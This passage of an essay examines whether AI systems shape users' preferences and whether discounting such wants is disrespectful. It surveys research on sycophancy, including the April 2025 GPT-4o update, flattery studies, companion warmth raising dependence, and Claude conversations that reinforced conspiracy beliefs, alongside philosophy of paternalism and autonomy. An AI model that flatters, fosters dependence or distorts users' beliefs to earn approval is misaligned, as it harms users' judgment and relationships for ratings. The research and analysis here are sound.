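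A company could also shorten the period over which it scores the assistant. Over H weeks, where H is at least two, friends earn 8H and chat earns 10 + 9(H − 2), which is 9H − 8. The plans tie at eight weeks, and chat leads after that. Over the first four weeks, friends would win by 32 to 28. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the long-run average rating available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a long enough scoring period will make the change worthwhile.

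Scoring a system over short periods also has a weakness, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click right away, but the loss of trust it causes shows up only over a longer period, so a system scored one step at a time will keep choosing it.

### The flattering update of April 2025

Carroll and colleagues worked with invented cases and assumed that they knew everyone's reward functions. Evidence about real users has since accumulated for separate parts of the loop. A high rating or a return visit shows that someone approved, but it is easy to misread as evidence that the AI system changed what they want. To show such a change, researchers also need to know what people would have wanted otherwise, and the best way to find out is to assign people at random to systems that behave differently.

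An update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, provides evidence about approval. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI said the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company adjusted the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

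The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, and OpenAI sided with the users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

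The episode supports the last two steps of the loop. Users approved of the model's behaviour, and training on approval probably helped to produce it. But there is no sign that anyone's wants changed. Users may have enjoyed flattery all along, and the update was available for only a few days. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings is hard to isolate.

### How flattery affects judgment

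*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how flattering replies affect the people who read them. The researchers first measured how common such replies are. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected only cases where the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, and the models took the user's side in 51% of them.

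The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds talking to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Some talked to a sycophantic version and the rest to one that did not take their side.

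Participants who received flattery were more convinced that they were in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. The reply's tone, warm or neutral, made no significant difference to people's judgments or intentions, and neither did whether they believed a human or an AI had written it.

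Participants also rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, those who received such replies were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions.

The lower willingness to apologise is a changed want, because after a single conversation people were less inclined to make peace with a friend, partner or colleague than they would otherwise have been. It is not a want for the AI system, however. The ratings and the intention to return show that people approved of the flattering replies. People probably already liked being agreed with, and the experiments did not test whether a flattering conversation strengthens that liking. Training on approval is still risky, since the replies that distorted people's judgment also earned better ratings.

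The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as endorsement, so they compared flattery with disapproval. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people humbler rather than flattery making them more self-righteous.

### Wanting an AI companion more and enjoying it less

The clearest evidence that an AI system can increase people's desire for AI companionship comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The trial relies on a distinction from psychology between liking an experience (finding it pleasant) and wanting it (being driven to seek or continue it). The two usually go together, but in some addictions people pursue something they enjoy less and less.

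Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. At +1, an open model called Llama-3.1-70B gave warm, humorous replies that included expressions of emotion and claims of personal experience. At −1, its replies were cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to one of five settings of the vector. Participants talked to their version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

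Participants came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less over time. At first, they rated them 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding versions. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the relationship-avoiding versions more.

Signs of wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that that week's conversations had ended. Those with relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher on average, and their sadness rose faster. Much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, they felt less and less understood by the AI.

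Kirk and colleagues also asked participants before and after the trial how likely they were to seek AI companionship in the future. After adjusting for the first answer, they found that people who had used relationship-seeking versions scored 5.83 points higher than people who had used relationship-avoiding ones. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session, the version they used made no significant difference to their answers a month later. Although the relationship-seeking versions increased the desire for companionship, they had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health after four weeks.

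This result shows a changed preference, not just approval. Participants received the versions at random, so the difference between versions probably caused the change. The want is for AI companionship itself, which fits the definition of an AI-cultivated want. Still, 5.83 points is a modest shift, and participants reported an intention they may not have acted on. Everyone in the trial also used some version of the AI, so part of the gap may come from the cold versions putting people off rather than the warm ones increasing the desire for companionship.

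Wanting and liking both increased in 45% of participants, as one would expect if they had found something worthwhile. In another 23%, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person shows this second pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal. The participants were a cross-section of the British public, so these figures may not apply to people who are housebound.

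The researchers fixed how relationship-seeking the model was in advance and did not retrain it on participants' ratings, so the trial leaves out the last step of the loop, but its results suggest how that step would go. Developers typically collect ratings after single conversations, which is when the relationship-seeking versions had their largest lead. Training on those ratings would select for warmth because of its early appeal, and wanting would grow as a side effect. In the ten-week example, chat began with poor ratings, so a company that looked only at the short term would not have interfered with the user's friendships. Warmth is more like clickbait, because it is popular from the first conversation and becomes less so later.

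A moderate relationship-seeking setting of +0.5 had the strongest effects on attachment and on the desire for future companionship, and the most intense setting was less appealing. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had been increasing. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.28. Raising the setting also made the model more sycophantic, so a user may get warmth and flattery together.

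### Approval and regret in real conversations

Experiments can isolate causes, but they cannot show how often these effects occur in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. AI models read and classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

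Sharma and colleagues consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Because transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. An AI system might confirm a user's belief in a plot against them (reality distortion), decide for the user who is a good person (value judgment distortion) or write every message the user sends to a partner (action distortion).

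They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. To study approval, they used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm | Approval where there was moderate or severe potential | Approval where harm had occurred |
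|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Personal topics carried more risk, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because users may never notice the harm or may not come back to mention it.

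Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with the potential for harm. One explanation is that people like being told they are right. Another, offered by Sharma and colleagues, is that people may have a robust desire to defer, that is, to let someone else decide. They do not regard this as a problem in itself, since adults sometimes choose to hand authority to others and patients reasonably treat doctors as experts. Someone who asks Claude to word a difficult message may be getting the help they want. The ratings are compatible with either explanation. They also cannot show that Claude changed anyone's preferences, because the researchers did not follow the same people over time or compare them with people who had received different replies.

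It is also unclear how much such ratings shape the finished model. Developers often train a chatbot using a preference model, a second AI system that predicts which responses people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 responses to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices did not change the share of disempowering replies much. This preference model did not favour such replies as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably discourage them.

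Approval did fall in some cases where harm had occurred. Conversations with harm to users' actions or value judgments received far fewer thumbs-up than average. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to a partner, an ex-partner or a relative. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to recognise these harms, so low ratings are to be expected, and the drop shows that people disapprove once they notice that something has gone wrong.

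Most users who came to hold false beliefs did not notice. A second group of about 50 cases included people who had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most continued to believe. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Rated conversations with signs of this kind of harm received more thumbs-up than average. A company that searched its thumbs-down ratings for harm might find users who regretted a message to an ex-partner, but it would probably miss users who were grateful for their new beliefs.

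## The dilemma stated and tested premise by premise

A friend, a support worker or the company behind the app might have to decide how to treat the two users' preference for spending evenings with an AI companion. The argument that they all face a dilemma is as follows.

1. Anyone who responds to a want either gives it full weight or discounts it.
2. Giving full weight to a manipulated want certifies it as the person's own and as good evidence of benefit.
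3. Discounting a want disrespects the person who holds it.
4. Neither the want nor what the person says about it shows whether it was manipulated.
5. So every policy risks either certifying a manipulated want or disrespecting someone.

Much of the argument's force comes from two vague expressions, "full weight" and "disrespect". Each has several meanings, and the premises are true under some and false under others.

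### Permitting a want, helping with it and counting it as evidence

Giving a want full weight could mean permitting the user to act on it, helping them do so, or counting it as evidence of what benefits them. The first user's friends permit the evenings with the app if they don't interfere. An AI assistant helps if it declines a dinner invitation so that the user can stay in. The company counts the want as evidence if it takes return visits as a sign of benefit and trains its next model to get more of them.

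Someone can permit an act without endorsing it. A friend can leave the first user alone and still believe that the app is doing harm. This friend has neither overruled the want nor accepted it as a guide to the user's good, so premise 1 leaves out a third option.

Helping is harder to classify. A taxi driver who takes someone to a casino does not endorse gambling, but an assistant that handles the same request every week has more influence over what happens next. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI system may pursue a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing their capacity to revise it. If the assistant declines enough invitations for a user, the user's friends may stop sending them, which would make the want harder to outgrow even though the assistant never judged it.

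Premise 2 is true when a company uses a want as training evidence, because the training makes sense only if the want indicates some benefit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* distinguishes satisfying an induced preference from the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment a person endorses and can revise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" to mean a process in which a system's objectives become part of what its users want.

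People also want more than one thing at a time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research that separates short-term wants from practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and general values. The first user may want a cosy evening with the app and also want to be a loyal friend. Giving full weight to the wish for a cosy evening means giving less to the wish to be a loyal friend, so an observer can discount a want by appealing only to the user's own values.

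### What is insulting about paternalism

Some philosophers think paternalism is objectionable partly because of the attitude behind it, and their view supports premise 3. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, gives the example of Angus, who is trying to quit smoking but tends to give in when he sees his favourite brand. Every morning his brother Malcolm goes round the local shops and buys up all the cartons. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights and may even help him do what he most wants. But he treats Angus like a child, because he works around Angus's judgment when he could have talked to him.

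Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism fits this case. She says one person acts paternalistically towards another when they aim to affect the other person, or matters properly under that person's control, by substituting their own judgment or agency for the other's because they think their own is in some respect better. This insults the other person by failing to respect their capacity to judge or act, or their right to be in charge of the matter.

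Jonathan Quong's definition is narrower. The paternalist must be trying to benefit the other person and be motivated by a negative judgment about that person's ability to decide or cope well, given the relevant information. Quong thinks this demeans an adult's moral status by treating them as unable to pursue their own good. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Marshall, he says that such treatment is only presumptively wrong, so strong enough reasons can justify it. Paternalism also need not involve coercion. A state acts paternalistically if it subsidises worthwhile activities because it doubts that citizens would choose them unaided.

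An AI company's policy can be paternalistic under one definition but not the other. Suppose the company ends every conversation after an hour because it fears lawsuits and does not trust its users to stop. Shiffrin could call this paternalism because the company substitutes its judgment for the users' on how they spend their evenings, but Quong could not, because the company isn't trying to benefit its users.

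Quong's phrase about relevant information matters for the first user, whose want a reviewer might discount because the company never disclosed that it had trained the app to bring people back. The reviewer would then be criticising what the company told the user, and need not think badly of the user's judgment. But if the user learns about the training and still prefers the app, a reviewer who continues to discount the want has to doubt the user's reasoning, willpower or emotional control, all of which Quong's account covers.

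### Overriding, belittling and stigmatising

An app overrides its user if it locks them out at nine o'clock. It does much the same if it secretly becomes duller after an hour, which is Malcolm's method. Cholbi (2016) argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that respect requires deference even to people who exercise their judgment imperfectly. On this view, taking over the first user's decision is at least presumptively wrong, even if the app did manipulate that user.

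Cholbi also explains why persuading someone, or acting with their consent, is different. An app that gives the user reasons to call a friend leaves the decision with the user. If Angus had asked Malcolm to buy up the cigarettes, Malcolm would have been carrying out Angus's own plan. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. A user who has asked the app to stop at nine may well want to continue when the time comes. If the app stops anyway, it discounts that want without disrespect, so premise 3 is not true in general.

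Someone can belittle a person without interfering with them, but merely having a low opinion of them does not seem to be enough. In Fox's summary, the philosopher David Enoch argues that people have no moral right to be thought well of, because others should form their beliefs on the evidence. Fox gives the example of someone who refuses to admit that Serena Williams is a great tennis player, and who is mistaken but has not wronged her. Likewise, an observer who privately concludes that the first user was manipulated has not wronged that user. Fox makes an exception for people who discount the credibility of a whole group, and this would apply to an observer who distrusted the housebound user on the assumption that disabled people do not know their own minds.

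*Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system that infers people's motivations from their behaviour, notes that AI outputs often sound authoritative and so hide the subjective judgments involved. It adds that users may be uncomfortable with how much a system can infer about them, especially when the inference sounds critical. An app that tells a user "you have become dependent on me" presents a guess as a finding. People can also take offence where nobody judged them. Fox discusses Nicolas Cornell's example of a park ranger who bans climbing on some rocks to protect rare lichens. Climbers could reasonably read the ranger's sign as "I know better". A company that shortened conversations to save computing costs might give the same impression.

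Stigma arises when a diagnosis lowers someone's standing with other people. Fox quotes Terlazzo's worry that those who see others as "faulty or damaged creatures" may stop treating them as equals. An employer or insurer who saw the label "emotionally dependent" on a user's account might do the same, even if the app never restricted that user's evenings. A statistic that identifies nobody is much less likely to cause stigma.

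Leaving a user's rating out of the training data normally does none of these things. The user can still spend the evening as they chose, nobody needs to label them, and how a company trains its next model is not ordinarily the user's decision, though it would affect them if the new model replaced a companion they relied on. So premise 3 is weakest for training evidence, where premise 2 is strongest. For overriding the user's want, premise 3 is strongest and premise 2 is weakest, because locking the user out is disrespectful, but permitting the evenings does not certify anything.

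Deference isn't always respectful either. Fox thinks that paternalism carries no special insult, and that it is one of many ways to fail to respect a person's status as an equal, as burglary is. A company that exploits the first user's loneliness for revenue has therefore already shown disrespect, and accepting the result at face value does not correct that. Fox also thinks that genuine concern for the person makes paternalism less insulting, and that a complete lack of consideration is worse.

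### Whom the feminist arguments protect

The four feminist arguments against discounting people's preferences were about women living in poverty and under unjust customs. Not all of these arguments apply to both users.

The bargaining argument holds that people who comply with bad conditions may be choosing sensibly within them. It fits the second user well, because this user has compared an evening on the app with an exhausting trip or an evening alone. The first user seems to face no such constraint. But if the evenings on the app continue for a year, the friends may drift away, and the app may become the best option left. The first user would then be choosing sensibly, but within limits that the app's manipulation helped to create.

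The argument that autonomy protects people from interference covers both users, as long as the protection does not depend on ideal conditions. In Marshall's interview, Quong outlines a demanding theory by Joseph Raz, on which an autonomous life requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. The first user lacks full independence and the second lacks adequate options, so if only fully autonomous people were protected, the first would lose some protection for being a victim and the second for being housebound. Khader's reasons for opposing such a result apply to both. They are reasons against interfering with the users, but they do not entitle the company to treat the users' wants as proof of benefit. They also count against manipulation, which itself interferes with a person's judgment.

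The second user has considerable authority because people know their own situation. This user knows how tiring the trip is and how long the evenings are without company. The first user likewise knows what giving up the app would be like, but not how the company trained it or how other users' habits changed. This is a reason to trust both users about the effects of a change, but a much weaker reason to trust the first user about where the want came from.

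The warning that ignorant help does harm applies to both users, whatever the source of their wants, because it concerns the helper's ignorance. Taking the app away could leave the second user with nothing to do in the evenings, and it could hurt the first user, whose friends may no longer be available. A company with complete transcripts knows more than a visiting official in some respects, but it may know little about either user's life away from the app.

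### How often a test would be wrong

Premise 4 is roughly right about what users say. The second user can give a reason that others can check, that the trip is exhausting, so testimony is worth something. But the first user may also have reasons, such as that friends are hard work, and the app may have suggested them. A further difficulty, according to research that Kanwal and Tran review, is that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. They favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the odds are identical. People also often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. A user may therefore grow fonder of the app partly because they chose it, whatever the app did.

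Other evidence includes training records and randomised trials. A trial can show that one version of an app changes preferences more than another, but not which users' preferences it changed. Kirk and colleagues' trial gave results of this kind. A company might know roughly how many users it had influenced without being able to identify them.

Suppose 1,000 users of an app want the same thing, and the app manipulated 100 of them into wanting it. A test correctly flags 80% of these 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. It flags 80 + 90 = 170 people, and 90 of those flags (53%) are wrong. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how common manipulation is.

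| Manipulated users in 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 93% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 11% |

If 100 of 1,000 users have been manipulated, deferring to everyone means accepting 100 manipulated wants, while discounting everyone means wrongly discounting the wants of the other 900. The test makes 110 errors, slightly more than deference, because it misses 20 manipulated users and wrongly flags 90 others. Compared with deference, it accepts 80 fewer manipulated wants but wrongly discounts 90 more of the others, so it is worth using only if accepting a manipulated want is more than 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125 times as bad as wrongly discounting another. Discounting everyone would avoid accepting the remaining 20 manipulated wants but would wrongly discount 810 more of the others, so it is better than the test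 only if accepting a manipulated want is more than 810 ÷ 20 = 40.5 times as bad.

How the company uses the result therefore matters a great deal. A wrongful lockout could leave a housebound person alone every evening, which may be as bad as leaving a manipulated user free to continue. If so, the company should not lock anyone out based on this test. But wrongly leaving a rating out of the training data does its author very little harm, while including a manipulated one can affect everyone who uses the next model. The second harm could then be more than 40.5 times the first, in which case the company would do best to treat none of the 1,000 ratings as evidence of benefit.

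An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 200 of the 900 users whom the app did not manipulate are housebound, and the test treats long hours of use and few visitors as warning signs. It might wrongly flag 60 of these 200 and only 30 of the other 700. The overall rate would still be 10%, but it would be 30% for housebound users, who have the best reasons for their preference, and about 4% for the rest.

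Even these calculations are optimistic. Nobody can establish that a test catches 80% of manipulated users without another way to tell which users were manipulated. Many real wants will also have several causes, of which manipulation is only one.

### When the company makes the diagnosis

The official in Khader's example did not create the shortage of jobs that made early marriage attractive, and did not profit from it. An AI company may have helped create the want it is assessing, and may profit from that want. It also holds the best evidence, because it has the conversations and training records.

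The danger is that the company finds too little manipulation. It could use a stricter test that caught only 30 of the 100 manipulated users and wrongly flagged only 18 of the others. The share of flags that were wrong would fall from 53% to 38%, which the company could present as greater respect for its users. But it would also accept the wants of 70 manipulated users instead of 20, and those users might be among its most frequent visitors. The company would then be protecting its revenue with arguments that feminists developed to protect poor women from officials.

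A company could also attribute a user's choices to manipulation when doing so suits its business. If the first user decided to quit, the app might suggest that the friends had put them up to it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that a model that understands someone's values and emotional vulnerabilities could produce unusually persuasive messages for that person. An app could therefore use the knowledge that helps it recognise manipulation to manipulate the user itself.

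Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, but warn that these systems can become paternalistic if they contain hidden value assumptions, push users towards a narrow set of values and present this as benevolence. Withholding a diagnosis can also be paternalistic. Cholbi counts keeping information from people for their own benefit as paternalism, so a company that concealed evidence of its influence to spare users' feelings would still be deciding for them.

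A company with a financial interest in its diagnosis of a user may still be right, but the diagnosis is weaker evidence when it matches the company's interests, and outsiders can't easily check it without access to the same records. Fox would partly excuse a mistaken paternalist who acted out of concern. When motives are mixed, Fox counts an act as paternalistic only to the degree that concern motivates it, so a company that restricts or encourages its users mainly for money has little claim to that excuse.

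### If adaptation explains nothing

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey argues that the focus on adaptive preferences is misplaced because adaptation is not what makes the troubling ones troubling. The child who stops wanting to fly and the undernourished woman have both adapted to what is possible, but only the woman goes hungry.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies that some adaptive preferences do contain a distinctive error. Someone with a long drive to work prefers a fuel-efficient car to one with a more elegant interior. If the efficient car becomes unavailable, they have a good reason to buy the other one, but no reason to decide that fuel efficiency matters less, because the drive is as long as before. The fox makes a similar mistake if he treats the height of the grapes as a reason to think them sour.

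On this view, the housebound user can sensibly stop planning trips across town, but would be mistaken to conclude, just because the trips are impossible, that seeing friends was never worth much. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* likewise argues that many adaptive preferences philosophers have dismissed as irrational are fully rational and worth pursuing.

The reply to Dorsey does not help with the first user, whose friends never became unavailable. A version of Dorsey's objection also applies to wants cultivated by AI. An assistant might have encouraged someone to join a choir, so an AI system's role in producing a want doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Critics of the companion app have to name something else, such as that it hid its purpose, exploited the user's loneliness or caused the user to lose their friends.

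If Dorsey is right, having few options is no reason in itself to distrust the second user's want. The first user's case depends on what the complaint is. If it is manipulation, that is still hard to detect. If it is the loss of friends, an observer doesn't need to trace the want's history, but does have to tell a user who says the evenings are good that they are bad. This contradicts the user more directly than a claim about how the want arose. The company still needs some reason beyond the user's approval to believe that the evenings do the user good.

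## Asking what a person would endorse on reflection

One way out of the dilemma is to let users decide which of their own wants deserve weight. Someone who doubts the first user's preference for the app could ask whether the user, after thinking it over, is glad to have that preference. If so, they treat it as the user's own, and if not, they can discount it on the user's authority. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and John Christman developed influential versions of this test, both of which are procedural accounts of autonomy.

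### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a smoker's craving for a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. The smoker may also want to be rid of the craving, or at least not to act on it. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants the job enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that want, because deep down she would rather have defied her parents and become a painter.

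On Frankfurt's account, a desire is less autonomous if its holder does not endorse it. The first user's desire for the app would be less autonomous if they enjoyed using it every evening but wished they still preferred their friends. The cause of a desire does not affect how autonomous it is on this account.

Christman's 1991 proposal took a preference's history into account. As Enoch (2020) summarises it in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, a preference is autonomous if the person would have endorsed it after reflecting on how it came about. History plays a smaller part in Christman's revised account of 2009, but critical reflection remains central. Christman thinks it would be too demanding to require people to actively endorse every want. Few people, for example, ever ask themselves why they like the food they grew up with.

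A user could pass Frankfurt's test and fail Christman's. They might be happy to want the app until they learn that the company trained it to bring them back.

Both tests look respectful because the user remains the judge. The observer doesn't need a theory of the good life or a low opinion of the user's reasoning. Enoch notes that Frankfurt's test is morally neutral, since one can apply it without first deciding which preferences are good. If the first user wishes they preferred their friends, a friend who helps them keep a dinner date is carrying out the user's own plan.

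This advantage is weaker when the user hasn't actually reflected, because someone else then has to predict what they would endorse. A company that decides its users would not endorse their evenings with the app has still diagnosed a problem with what they want, even if it describes that problem in terms of their own values.

A failed test doesn't give anyone permission to step in either. Enoch separates two values that people call autonomy. Non-alienation means living by commitments that are truly one's own, and sovereignty means having the final say. An app that locked out the first user at nine o'clock might bring their evenings closer to their deeper commitments, but it would still take the decision away from them.

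### What clicks leave out

Brown applies Frankfurt's idea to recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts, videos or products a person sees. To rank posts, a social media platform predicts how each user will react to them. In a simplified formula that Brown reproduces, a likely share counts ten times as much as a likely "like", and expected viewing time also raises the score. The formula also subtracts points for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. It has no term for whether users want to be the kind of person who watches the posts it ranks highly.

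Brown imagines someone who scrolls past one video and spends twelve seconds on the next. They may have enjoyed it, hated it, or found it eye-catching despite thinking such videos are a waste of time. Or their spouse may have been talking to them, so they didn't watch it at all. The platform records twelve seconds in every case. Brown concludes that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires.

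The example shows that clicks are ambiguous, but not that they usually mislead. Showing that would require evidence that people would prefer to behave differently. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Many participants evidently wanted to use their phones less than they otherwise would have, although they kept most of their screen time.

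A limit of this kind is an unusually respectful way to find out what users endorse, because they set it themselves and nobody else has to interpret their behaviour. Brown also suggests surveys, a choice between differently curated feeds, and recommenders that users can talk to. Many people see no point in using platforms' current controls, though Brown thinks more ambitious ones might do better.

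### The standards that developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have, and the company uses it in training. The document treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the user would approve of it "on reflection". A user who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it.

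Askell and colleagues treat a person's reliance on Claude differently if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the reliance is not in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Askell and colleagues want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. They consider flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation corrosive, but they also consider paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

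This combines two standards, what the person would endorse and what is in their interest. The two conflict if a user approves of a form of reliance after careful thought, but Claude infers that it is bad for them. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and they leave the balance largely to Claude's judgment. Claude must then predict from the conversation what someone would endorse, and its own earlier replies may have influenced what they would endorse.

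OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's public framework for how its models should behave, gives more weight to what users explicitly ask for. OpenAI says it values human autonomy and does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. Many of the rules are defaults that users can change. Users can override some of these defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, only by explicit instruction, so that the defaults do not drift unnoticed.

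An explicit instruction requires some reflection, because the user has to notice the change they want and put it into words. But people can explicitly ask for something that an AI system has taught them to want. OpenAI also commits to optimising responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To apply this to the first user, the company would have to decide whether the evenings benefit the user because the user now enjoys them, because the user would endorse them on reflection, or for some other reason.

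In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI says it is adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It has also updated the Model Spec to make explicit that a model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

### When the influence reaches a person's standards

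The main objection to any test of this kind is that whatever shaped a want may also have shaped the values by which the person judges it. Enoch returns to the woman who goes hungry so that her husband can have more than he needs. Suppose she identifies completely with this preference and has no desire, at any level, that conflicts with it. On Frankfurt's account, nothing is wrong with her autonomy, but Enoch finds her less autonomous than she would be if she had such a desire.

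Frankfurt could reply that if no part of the woman objects to the arrangement, there is no self for it to violate. Enoch calls this picture depressing, because it would mark "oppression's absolute victory", and thinks philosophers should accept it only if they have no alternative. Christman's test has the same problem. If the woman judges the upbringing that taught her to eat last by the values it gave her, she may well approve of the upbringing too.

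Adaptation can even begin with a second-order desire. Enoch points out that the fox, while he still wants the grapes, may already want to stop wanting them. When the want disappears, his desires no longer conflict. Similarly, a lonely user might be tired of missing their friends and wish the feeling would stop. An app that dulled it would satisfy that second-order desire as well as fill the evening.

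Some philosophers accept the result. Christman has said that oppression is consistent with autonomy, and Suzy Killmister accepts a similar consequence of her own theory. They have a point, since Enoch agrees that no preference is entirely self-created. An observer who took contentment as proof of deep influence could also never be proved wrong, because they would treat a woman's complaints as evidence of oppression and her contentment as evidence of worse oppression.

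Enoch avoids this by claiming only that endorsement *may* indicate how deep the oppression goes, not that it proves there was any. Enoch therefore argues that such preferences are less autonomous because injustice helped to cause them.

Endorsing a want on reflection is weaker evidence that the want wasn't manipulated if the manipulation could also have changed the person's standards for judging it. Suppose again that an app has manipulated 100 of its 1,000 users into wanting it. All the users reflect, and 90% of the other 900 endorse the want. Perhaps only half of the manipulated users would endorse it if their standards were unchanged, but they might endorse it as often as everyone else if the manipulation had changed their standards too.

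| | Manipulated users who endorse the want | Other users who endorse it | Manipulated share of those who endorse | Manipulated share of those who reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards unchanged | 50 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 6% | 36% |
| Standards changed | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 10% | 10% |

In the second case, asking people to reflect doesn't help identify who was manipulated, because the share is 10% among both those who endorse their wants and those who reject them, the same as before anyone was asked. Even in the first case, the share falls only from 10% to 6% among users who endorse their wants. A rejection is more useful because it raises the share to 36% if the users' standards are unchanged and, whatever the cause, shows that the user would like help to change.

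### Reflecting with the same AI system

Some philosophers hope AI systems will help people reflect. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personalised adviser that builds one model of the user as they are and another of the person they would like to be, then gives advice intended to narrow the gap between them. Lang proposes that the adviser and the user should reason together. The adviser asks questions and points out where the user's behaviour departs from their stated values. Both must give reasons, and the user decides.

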